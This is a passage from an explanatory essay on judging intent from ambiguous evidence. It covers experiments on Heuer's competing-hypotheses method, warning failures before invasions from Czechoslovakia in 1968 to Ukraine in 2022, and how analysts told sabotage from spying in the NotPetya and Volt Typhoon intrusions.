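| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

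The method did not make the analysts more accurate. The trained group's average error was 0.43 standard deviations larger, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. Mandel and colleagues conclude that the method can make assessments worse, but this trial is weak evidence of harm, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the method had no effect. The confidence interval for the unstandardized difference in error runs from a benefit of 0.02 to a harm of 0.11, so a large benefit is unlikely.

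Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and gave every tribe 25% would have had an average error of about 0.13. One who repeated the tribes' relative sizes would have had an average error of about 0.10, less than half that of either group.

The trained analysts were better at recognising which facts were useful, by 1.59 standard deviations, but this did not make their probability estimates more accurate. Analysts in the control group who rated the facts more accurately also tended to make smaller errors, but this relationship was almost absent in the trained group.

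One possible reason is that people neglected the tribes' sizes. Acanda best matches the 12 facts, and its probability would be 36% if the tribes were equally large. The actual probability is 8% because so few people are Acanda. Heuer's method has no step for including such prior probabilities. If an analyst counts a fact against a tribe whenever it is true of fewer than half the tribe's members, Acanda, Bango and Conda each have five facts against them and Dengo has seven. Dengo therefore ranks last, although it is the second most likely tribe.

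The results for bias were mixed. Twenty of the trained analysts and eight of the control group took some account of how diagnostic the facts were. Fifteen of the trained analysts tested whether their conclusion would survive a change in their assumptions, compared with one in the control group. But both groups were about equally likely to list every hypothesis, and few in either group relied only on favourable evidence.

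The trained analysts were less consistent. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule the same way to every fact, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose working could be checked. Nine is too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that the method made analysts more systematic.

### Later trials

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, summarise a 2019 trial in which Martha Whitesmith gave participants an intelligence scenario and found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. According to a reader's notes on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents, her participants were seven British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London. If so, her results are weak evidence about experienced analysts.

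Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked people playing analysts to give probabilities before and after using the method. The participants' estimates broke the rules of probability more often afterwards, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, although the second added no information, and they did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

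Karvetski and Mandel then recruited 227 Canadian graduates online for a more realistic experiment. Each participant judged whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" to express probability, and informants had ratings for reliability and credibility. Participants first stated the probability each term meant to them, so the researchers could compare their later judgements with the results of applying Bayes' rule to those probabilities.

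The group that used Heuer's method did no better than the other group on any of several tests of coherence. In both groups, participants gave different answers to cases with the same structure and changed their minds too little in response to evidence. Those who used the method also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis. For example, a report of a 50% chance that a suspect is a gang member should count equally for both hypotheses, but people may read it as support for the one it mentions. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment did not measure accuracy, and its participants were members of the public.

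Some supporters expect the method to work better in groups, where a shared matrix can make disagreements clearer. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study of nine three-person student groups that all used a collaborative version of the method. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger when members began with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the method had reduced the bias.

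### Counting only the evidence against

The method's most disputed rule is to rank hypotheses only by the evidence against them. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five pieces of evidence, rated from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rule counts only the negative ratings, so B ranks above A despite A's four ratings of 2.

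Whether B is less likely depends on the probabilities that the ratings represent. Suppose 2 means 80%, 1 means 65%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. If the pieces of evidence are independent, they favour A by about 1.7 to 1, and the rule has picked the wrong hypothesis because it discarded the evidence that A explained better.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But an intelligence hypothesis is usually about a particular case, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single report can rarely refute it.

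The rule's ranking also depends on how analysts use the scale. Suppose three analysts broadly agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. All of them score each of the five pieces against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst scores each of the three pieces against B as −2, so B totals −6 and looks less likely than A. The second gives only two of the three a −2 and the other a −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third gives all three a −1, so B totals −3 and looks more likely.

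Heuer meant the rule to stop analysts from merely collecting support for a favourite explanation, and looking for evidence against each hypothesis is a sensible way to do that. However, it does not require analysts to ignore favourable evidence when adding up the results. They could look hard for contrary evidence and then use the likelihood ratio of everything they found.

Supporters also argue that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. Mandel and colleagues therefore compared each analyst's ranking with the correct one. The average correlation was 0.29 in the trained group and 0.24 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

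The counting rule is unlikely to explain much of the trained group's poor performance, because most of the group did not follow it. Only five of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, and 19 combined favourable and unfavourable evidence despite their training. British Defence Intelligence has also altered the rule. Under its manual, analysts judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and add up the scores. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when organisations teach the method than of how well it would work if analysts followed every step.

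### What improved people's judgement

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the training did. Their probabilities added up to far more than 100%, so Mandel and colleagues adjusted each set by the smallest amount that would correct the total. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15, and dividing each probability by the total instead cut it to 0.13.

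Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit came from combining just two or three analysts' estimates. But averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme guesses towards the middle. The analysts' rankings are better evidence that they knew something, because averaging made those rankings more accurate but didn't improve random ones.

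Training in probability may also help. In an earlier study by Mandel, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. Mandel and colleagues also cite a study of a secret prediction market for American analysts, in which participants could see the group's combined forecast. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions.

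Another approach is to give people better questions. McCaslin and colleagues used conditional trees to produce questions, and forecasters expected the answers to change their minds more than answers to popular forecasting questions would. The British trial is a reason to be cautious about such expectations, because its trained analysts rated the usefulness of evidence well but were no more accurate.

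### What the experiments leave out

Defenders of the method object that these tasks are unlike real analysis. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why the method should help with harder problems when it fails on an easy one. Their argument is reasonable for combining evidence, but less convincing for skills that the easy task did not require.

One such skill is thinking of the right explanation. The British analysts received the names of all four tribes, and the graffiti suspects could only be gang members or artists. Both tasks supplied every hypothesis, so neither could test whether the brainstorming in Heuer's first step works.

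The tribe experiment also ruled out deception, since the captured man had supposedly taken a truth serum. The graffiti cases included doubtful informants, but nobody adapted to what the participants looked for. Trained analysts were much more likely to test whether their conclusion depended on a few facts. That check could help when an adversary has planted one of those facts, but it was unlikely to improve accuracy in a task where every fact was true.

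Finally, the British analysts finished within a morning or an afternoon. Lehner's participants received their evidence in stages, but following a threat for months is very different, because reports conflict and colleagues come and go. Over that time, a written matrix might help people remember why they rejected an explanation and notice when new evidence should revive it. It would be less useful if analysts often departed from their own records, as nine of the 25 trained analysts did in a single session.

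## Military build-ups: exercise, pressure or invasion

A government that masses troops near a neighbour may want to train them, to frighten the neighbour into concessions, or to invade. Each aim requires it to move units, fuel and ammunition to much the same places. An exercise without supply lorries would not show whether the army could fight. A threat is more convincing if the troops could carry it out, so a leader who only wants concessions has reason to prepare almost as thoroughly as one who wants a war.

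The leader may also not have decided whether to attack. In May 1973, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt's threats against Israel were consistent with both preparations for war and an attempt to stimulate diplomacy. They added that he might create such an atmosphere of crisis that backing down would seem more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking (Penney 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). A leader who starts by bluffing can therefore end up invading, and his troops may not move when he changes his mind.

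### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began to liberalise the country. Soviet leaders feared that his reforms would spread and weaken the Warsaw Pact, their military alliance. Soviet troops gathered near the border in March. When more troops moved in May, American analysts took it for a show of force meant to slow the reforms, according to the CIA's (2009) overview of its own warnings.

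A series of Warsaw Pact exercises followed. For one of them, a supply exercise that began on 23 July, the Soviet Union recalled reservists, took vehicles from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. The CIA overview draws here on Cynthia Grabo, an American warning analyst who studied the Soviet deception in a 1970 article. Observers found this exercise the most ominous of the series. Fuel brought to the border for a supply exercise can also be used in an invasion, so the exercise also serves as preparation for one.

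Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders held talks at the end of July, and in early August the Warsaw Pact issued a bland statement of unity. The crisis seemed to be over, although CIA analysts judged at about the same time that the Soviet forces were ready to intervene. Anyone who had read the build-up as pressure could conclude that the pressure had worked. Most Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia, but they stopped just across the border and left their route signs in place. That was evidence against a peaceful ending, but it was not strong, because the Soviet leaders might have kept the troops there to hold Dubček to his promises.

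The Soviet leaders had not yet decided to invade in early August, so no spy could have reported a decision. The CIA dates the decision to 18 August and Grabo to a day or two earlier. Radio monitors then noticed a blackout of Soviet military communications across central Europe. NSA's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night* mentions that the Warsaw Pact had announced a communications exercise on 10 August, so even the blackout had a possible innocent explanation.

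Better evidence arrived too late. An American satellite had photographed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses that distinguished them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Soldiers need such markings much more if they expect the other army to be hostile. The satellite returned its film in a canister, which the Americans did not recover until after the invasion.

On 20 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, learned that Soviet leaders had broken off their holidays for an urgent meeting in Moscow. He told President Lyndon Johnson that an invasion was probably coming. Johnson replied that the meeting was about the United States. Unlike Helms, he knew that the American and Soviet governments were about to announce talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

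The two men gave the same event different likelihood ratios. Suppose such a meeting had a 90% probability if an invasion was coming and 5% otherwise. The ratio is then 18, which raises the probability of invasion from 50% to 95%. If the arms talks made a meeting 70% likely even without an invasion, the ratio is only about 1.3 and the probability of invasion rises to just 56%. Johnson's reasoning about the meeting was sound, but an arms announcement did not explain the army on the Czechoslovak border.

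Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport that night, and about 250,000 troops followed. The Americans had known for more than two weeks that the invasion force was ready, but Helms's specific warning came only hours before the invasion. The CIA considers the episode largely a success because its analysts had warned of the danger all summer. History News Network's *The West was caught by surprise* reports that NATO officers conceded a week later that the Soviet camouflage had been good. Both accounts can be true, because the analysts knew that an invasion was possible but not when, or whether, it would come.

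Grabo later argued in *Anticipating Surprise*, a training text on warning, that warning is a judgement of probability and that analysts who wait for proof of the enemy's decision will usually wait too long. The invasion of Czechoslovakia supports her argument, since it came only a few days after the decision to attack.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

Egypt began a large exercise along the Suez Canal on 1 October 1973. Israel had held Egyptian and Syrian territory since the 1967 war, and both countries wanted it back. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), many Israeli officers worried because the Soviet Union, which armed Egypt, had used an exercise as cover for an invasion in 1968.

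The Israelis had already had several alarms. In April an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, had warned them that war would begin in mid-May. The army called up some reservists, though military intelligence insisted that an attack was very unlikely, and none came. According to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026), Egypt held manoeuvres near the canal from May to August, and Israel prepared for battle each time until the drills seemed routine.

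Some loss of alarm was reasonable. Suppose one of ten past exercises of this kind had turned into an attack. Five more harmless exercises would lower the rate from 10% to about 7%, or one in 15. Even this modest drop may be too large, because a government planning to attack under cover of an exercise has reason to hold harmless ones first, so they are weak evidence of its aim. False alarms also do not change the burdens or benefits of mobilising, so a defender should still mobilise at the same probability of attack as before.

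Brookings' *Enigma* notes another sign from the spring, which got less attention. When the Egyptian exercise ended in May, much of the artillery and canal-bridging equipment stayed near the front. Troops who leave such equipment behind can return quickly, and their next build-up will look smaller than it is because less has to be moved.

For the October exercise Egypt called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward. On 4 October it began to send reservists home and allowed some soldiers leave, as The Week reports. Normal leave is usually good evidence that no invasion is imminent, which gave Egypt a reason to fake it. Very few Egyptians had to keep the secret. Israel later questioned about 4,000 captured soldiers and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. About 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. Before then, an informant in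 an ordinary unit would have believed the build-up was an exercise and reported it as one.

Israeli intelligence explained the Syrian build-up differently. Its analysts supposed that Syria feared an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, compared with 250 during the May alarm, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, compared with two. Missile batteries can protect a country from air raids or protect its army as it advances, so the increase alone was weak evidence of which purpose Syria intended.

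Both explanations rested on what Israeli officials called "the concept", the assumption that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose and that Egypt would wait until it had long-range aircraft and Scud missiles. Brookings recounts that Marwan, the source of much of this belief, later reported that Sadat no longer meant to wait. The Soviet Union delivered Scuds in August anyway. The analysts kept using a low prior probability of war after the facts that had justified it no longer held.

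The clearest evidence came on 5 October, when Soviet aircraft began to evacuate the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria. This made little sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise, but it was consistent with Arab fears of an Israeli attack, which would have endangered the families just as much as an Arab one. In an intercepted telephone call, however, the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow, who was close to the Soviet leaders, said they were evacuating people because they expected Egypt and Syria to attack. Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

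American analysts had reached the same conclusion. Penney describes a report from mid-September that Egypt and Syria planned a joint operation and would move their forces under the guise of training, but it did not change the prevailing view. On 4 October the CIA's Middle East expert compared the Egyptian activity to the exercises of the previous two years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that Charles Allen, who helped to write that day's official assessment, later told a conference, "I don't know why we didn't give more warning".

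Reservists made up 80% of the Israeli army, and the country's plans assumed at least two days' notice to mobilise them. At 3:40 a.m. on 6 October, after meeting Marwan in London, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service called to say that war would start at 6 p.m. It started at 2 p.m., a little over ten hours after the warning.

### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear strike

A defender can also believe an attack is coming when nobody is planning one. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. Soviet leaders faced a new American arms programme, hostile speeches by President Ronald Reagan and frequent military exercises. They could interpret these as pressure, routine training or preparation for war.

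Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the programme's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its officers to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings in the evening. It also told them to watch for unusual slaughter of livestock and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

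Each sign is plausibly linked to war, but a ministry planning a nuclear strike will work late, and so will one preparing a budget. Suppose the probability of seeing lighted windows is 90% before a strike and 30% in an ordinary week. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a prior probability of one in 100,000 rises to about three in 100,000. If officers also count the cars and the guards as separate evidence with the same ratio, they multiply by 3 twice more and get about 27 in 100,000, even though a single late meeting could have produced all three signs.

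The instructions also made a routine of pseudodiagnosticity, the habit of examining only one explanation. Officers had to report signs they would expect before an attack, but had little reason to check how often those signs appeared in peacetime. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Officials in Moscow could then mistake their own fears for independent evidence from abroad.

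In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Until missiles are launched, an observer may see very little difference between practising a release and preparing one. The American Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany later that month could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, so if the Soviet Union had waited to be certain of an attack, it would have had almost no time to respond.

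The exercise ended without an attack, which settled the matter. How close it came to disaster is still disputed. An American advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders may have taken the danger of attack seriously, and that the United States had run a greater risk than it knew. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that there was no such scare. The records are stronger evidence of Soviet anxiety than of a near-decision to launch. Either way, the programme was a poor warning tool, because its indicators could raise the alarm far more easily than lower it.

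### Russia and Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

In spring 2021 Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and called it a test of readiness. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that they would return to their bases. President Joe Biden had by then offered Vladimir Putin a summit, and anyone who saw the build-up as pressure could cite this as a result. But some units left heavy equipment near the border when they withdrew, as the Egyptians had in May 1973.

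The second build-up began that autumn, and by the end it was larger and came with different political demands.

| Feature | Spring 2021 | Winter of 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in and near Ukraine | More than 100,000 | 169,000 to 190,000 by mid-February, on a US estimate that included separatists and internal security troops |
| Russian explanation | Readiness test | Exercises, including a joint one in Belarus |
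| Demands | No formal proposal | Draft treaties to stop NATO from expanding |
| Medical preparations | Military hospital visible in satellite photographs | Blood supplies, according to US officials |
| Announced withdrawal | April, but US officials said in May that only a few thousand troops had left and about 80,000 remained | 15 February, while US officials saw more troops arrive |

In April 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published satellite photographs that indicated a military hospital in Crimea, so a hospital alone did not distinguish an invasion from a show of force. On 28 January 2022 Reuters reported, citing three US officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine. Blood is a better indicator because it spoils, and stocks collected in late January would last only until about mid-March unless the army kept replacing them.

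Ben Hodges, a former commander of US forces in Europe, told Reuters that the blood did not guarantee an attack, but that Russia would not attack without it. If he was right, the absence of blood would have been more informative than its presence. A government that wanted to frighten Ukraine could also have moved some blood in the hope that American officials would notice. The report itself was disputed, as Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, denied it the next day.

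American and British officials had more than photographs of troops. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that US intelligence had obtained details of Putin's war plans by October 2021. The Americans shared their conclusions widely, but some allies complained that they weren't told how the Americans knew. Many officials also remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion.

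The French disagreed mainly about whether an invasion made sense. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but their mistake resembled Israel's in 1973. The Israelis correctly expected Egypt to have trouble winning and wrongly inferred that it would not attack.

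Governments can disagree about whether an invasion is coming even if they agree on the strength of the evidence. Suppose one starts with a 60% probability of invasion and another with 10%, and both then see evidence that is eight times as likely if an invasion is coming. The first government's estimate rises to 92% and the second's to 47%. To persuade the second government, an ally has to show it why its starting estimate is wrong, and more photographs of tanks would do that only slowly.

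Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, more than three months after the first American warnings and 27 days after the report about blood. This was far more notice than Israel had in 1973. It gave the United States and Britain time to send weapons, but the warnings did not prevent the invasion, and Ukraine's government played down the danger in public for fear of panic.

### Drills around Taiwan

In each of these cases, an observer could at least compare the build-up with a quieter period. China, which claims Taiwan, now operates ships and aircraft around the island so often that this comparison is becoming harder. In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the region, called the Chinese manoeuvres rehearsals and warned that exercises were close to the point where they could hide preparations for an attack. In its National Defense Report that October, Taiwan's defence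 ministry also discussed the danger of a drill turning into combat. At the end of December 2025, Chinese forces held another large live-fire exercise and practised blockading the island's ports.

A drill could turn into some kinds of attack without a separate build-up. Ships that practise a blockade are already in place to begin one, and units that fire missiles into the sea can aim them at land. In those cases, the scenarios might diverge only when China stops the first ship or the first missile hits Taiwan.

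A full invasion is different because China would have to carry a large army across a strait at least 130 kilometres wide and keep it supplied. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, argued in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022) that the preparations would be hard to miss. He expected China to increase missile production, stop soldiers from leaving at the end of their service and protect its economy from sanctions. Blood drives and field hospitals would follow nearer the time. His argument is persuasive for an invasion on that scale, but much less reassuring about a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island. China could also spread some of the slower preparations over several years so that they no longer stood out.

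A defender that gets little warning can try to shorten the time it needs to respond. In December 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry told legislators that units would respond to a sudden attack without waiting for orders from above. This saves time, but makes it more important that a local commander does not mistake a drill for an attack.

### Can better warning prevent surprise?

In the classic *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and that the leaders who use intelligence make the decisive mistakes more often than the people who collect it. Reforms bring their own problems. Analysts who always describe the worst case produce false alarms, which leaders learn to ignore. An official whose job is to argue against the consensus soon becomes part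 of the routine. Betts thought reforms could help a little, but that governments should also plan for being surprised.

Simple arithmetic supports part of his case. Suppose that five of 100 build-ups lead to an attack, and that the defender mobilises whenever it sees an indicator that appears before 80% of attacks and in 10% of other build-ups. It will catch four attacks, miss one and mobilise needlessly nine or ten times. If better intelligence collection improves the figures to 95% and 5%, both kinds of error become rarer but remain, as the defender will still miss one attack in 20 and have about five false alarms per 100 build-ups.

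This leaves much room for improvement. In 1973, for example, Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, but the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, refused to switch them on until the morning of the attack, even though his officers begged him to. The Wilson Quarterly adds that the defence minister and the chief of staff believed the devices were working and had found nothing. They therefore treated the silence as reassuring evidence, a mistake that can be explained without any theory of inevitable ambiguity.

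Organisational reform has a weaker record. After 1973 an Israeli commission recommended that other agencies also analyse intelligence, so that they could challenge the military's view. Brookings argues that this failed within a decade, because military intelligence was reluctant to contradict the foreign intelligence service over Lebanon in 1982. On the eve of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli security chiefs again debated whether they were seeing an exercise or preparations for an invasion, according to reporting cited by The Intercept (2023).

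Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, gave a more hopeful reply in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway and many foiled terrorist plots. He concluded that general warnings seldom prevent an attack, and success requires both precise intelligence about the enemy's plans and leaders willing to listen. In 1973 Israel received fairly precise intelligence from Marwan and others, but its leaders were not willing to listen until the morning of the attack.

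Dahl's comparison also addresses the focus on disasters that weakens much of the literature. Suppose historians find that leaders dismissed an accurate warning in 80% of failures. They can infer little about the cause until they count how often leaders did the same in cases that ended well. If that rate is also 80%, the dismissals do not distinguish failure from success.

Successful warnings are hard to count because some of them look like false alarms. If a defender mobilises and the attacker calls off the invasion, the public sees an expensive mobilisation and no war. Israel's partial call-up in May 1973 may have been needless, or it may have helped to change Sadat's mind, and only good evidence about his plans could show which. An agency that treats every such case as an error will teach its analysts to be less alarmed by the next build-up.

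Sorting the cases into successes and failures also leaves out partial successes. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Ukraine in 2022 fits this better than either label, because American analysts forecast the invasion correctly but persuaded only some allies, and Ukraine only partly used the time their warning gave it.

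## Computer intrusions by people and by AI agents

Hackers preparing to attack a computer network do much of the work inside the network itself, where it looks very much like spying. By contrast, an army has to gather before it invades, and satellites can photograph it.

### What spies, extortionists and saboteurs share

A spy wants to copy files, an extortionist wants to lock them until the owner pays, and a saboteur wants to destroy them or disrupt the equipment the network controls. All three have to get into the network first. The first computer they enter is rarely the one they want, so they usually steal passwords or other credentials and use them to move from machine to machine.

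Intruders with different aims also use the same tools. One is Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers. According to *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a modified version helped the destructive NotPetya malware spread in 2017. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that used Mimikatz while keeping hidden access to its victims for years. Finding Mimikatz is therefore good evidence of a break-in but weak evidence of the intruder's purpose.

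This overlap creates a danger for governments that Ben Buchanan described in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A country can build a missile at home, but an attack tailored to a particular network requires reconnaissance inside that network, often months or years ahead. A government that only wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

Governments also break into computers to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into five computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools and future targets. If the Chinese had discovered the intrusion, they would have had little reason to believe it was defensive. Even if they had believed it, they would have had reason to worry, because access gained for one purpose can serve another. Buchanan notes that the hackers who wiped computers at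 Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would require.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, discusses several clues to an intruder's purpose, none of them foolproof. More traffic between the intruder and hidden code may precede an attack, but it may also accompany routine spying. An intrusion that begins during a crisis, or that the intruder barely hides, may be meant for immediate use. The type of target can also help, since hackers are more likely to enter an industrial control system to prepare an attack than to collect intelligence.

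A correct judgement of an intruder's aim can go out of date because the aim can change. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and changed their aim later. An intruder can do this without doing anything the victim would notice, so an intruder's promise not to attack is hard to believe.

Damage doesn't prove sabotage either. In Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), Buchanan mentions Edward Snowden's claim that a spying operation that went wrong caused an internet outage in Syria in 2012. Buchanan doesn't know whether the claim is true, but such an accident is plausible.

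American officials twice mistook an intrusion for something worse in the late 1990s. In 1998, when tension with Iraq was high, they feared that Iraq had entered military networks to hinder a deployment. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, officials found Russian hackers in many unclassified networks, and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Buchanan describes that case as only espionage. Two cases that happen to be public cannot establish how often governments make this mistake.

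Removing an intruder works against both spies and saboteurs, so a government can do it without knowing the intruder's purpose. After a Russian intrusion into Pentagon systems in 2015, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said he did not know the motive but wanted the Russians out as fast as possible. Retaliation is much riskier, because a government that mistakes spying for preparation to attack may start the conflict it fears. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying on its nuclear deterrent for preparation to attack it.

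The likelihood of such an escalation is uncertain. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites studies that find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, and notes that states tend not to retaliate. But the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s, so the studies could not include the case that most worries Buchanan and Cunningham.

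### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware began locking computers in Ukraine and demanding payment in bitcoin. It reached around 65 countries within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya*. It shared code with Petya, a known piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's data and demands money to restore it), so extortion was the obvious explanation.

An extortionist needs some way to restore the data, or victims will soon stop paying. The original Petya gave each victim an identification code containing information that the criminals could use to recover the decryption key. *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, published on the security company Kaspersky's Securelist site, reports that the code on NotPetya's ransom screen was random, so nobody could extract a key from it.

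Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, had reached the same conclusion a few hours earlier, a day after the outbreak, by comparing the program with the 2016 version. The older program could reverse its changes to the disk, but the new one overwrote part of the disk without saving a copy.

Each finding had a weakness. A reader of Kaspersky's article objected that the attackers might have kept a table matching each random code to its key. CISA's analysts found no evidence of a link between the codes and the keys, but could not entirely rule one out. Suiche acknowledged that the overwritten part of the disk is unused on most computers. He also pointed out that the email address for payments no longer worked, but CISA explains that the email provider had shut it down. The shutdown hardly helps tell the scenarios apart, because a provider could have done the same to a real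 extortionist.

The attackers might also have been careless criminals. Suppose analysts initially put the probability of sabotage at 10%, and that 90% of saboteurs posing as extortionists would leave out a working recovery system, while 5% of real extortionists would break theirs by mistake. The lack of a working recovery system then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of sabotage, which raises the probability of sabotage to 67%. That leaves a 33% chance that the attackers were real extortionists who made a mistake.

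A blunder seemed less likely once investigators learned how much work had gone into the attack. The malware spread through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and CISA reports that the attackers had been inside its developer's systems as early as 14 April. Attackers that capable probably would not have made a mistake only in the part meant to collect money.

Suiche thought the ransom demand was a lure to make journalists look for criminals instead of a government. If so, the attackers were imitating criminals, which was easy because they could adapt existing ransomware. A working recovery system would have undermined their aim much more, because it would have let victims undo the damage.

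Even so, the disguise caused some confusion. In *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain*, Grooten (2017) found that experts still disagreed about the malware's name and other questions. CISA judged that NotPetya behaved more like destructive malware than ransomware. On 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the outbreak, the agency updated its alert to include the US government's attribution of NotPetya to the Russian military.

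Analysts could find the difference between the scenarios in the code within a day or two, but a victim who saw only the ransom screen might have discovered it by paying and getting nothing back.

### Volt Typhoon, 2024 to 2026

The analysts of NotPetya had a destructive program to examine, but the US agencies had to judge the purpose of Volt Typhoon intrusions that had not yet done any visible damage.

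In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services if a major crisis or conflict broke out. TSA (2024) described this as a shift in Chinese activity, which had previously focused mainly on espionage.

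The agencies called the group's targets and behaviour inconsistent with traditional espionage. The evidence in their advisory varies in strength.

| Observation | How it fits preparation for disruption | How it might fit spying |
|---|---|---|
| Victims included water and energy organisations, some of them small | An attack could cut off essential services | Few secrets to steal, but a small supplier may offer a way into a larger customer |
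| Little activity after the theft of credentials | The group was saving its access for later | A patient spy may also wait |
| Repeated theft of credentials, sometimes over several years | Old passwords stop working | A long-term spy has the same problem |
| No sign that the group copied other data | It did not need any | A poor fit, unless the theft went unseen |
| Movement towards systems that control equipment | A saboteur needs to reach them | A poor fit, since they hold less intelligence |

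The choice of targets and the movement towards control systems are the strongest evidence for telling the scenarios apart. In one confirmed case, the hackers reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. Long-term access is weaker evidence, because a successful spy would also want it. The agencies found signs that the group had stayed in some networks for at least five years.

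The lack of observed data theft is only limited evidence of planned sabotage, because Volt Typhoon deleted logs and relied on tools that the victims' own staff used, so investigators could have missed a theft. Suppose spies take data in 90% of such intrusions and would-be saboteurs in 5%. If investigators could see every theft, finding none would be 9.5 times as likely with a saboteur as with a spy. If they notice only half of all thefts, the ratio falls to about 1.8.

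The agencies had evidence from several victims, which together supports their conclusion better than any single item does. But "not consistent" is too strong for some of that evidence. Guam, for example, has important American military bases, and a spy could learn a lot from its communications.

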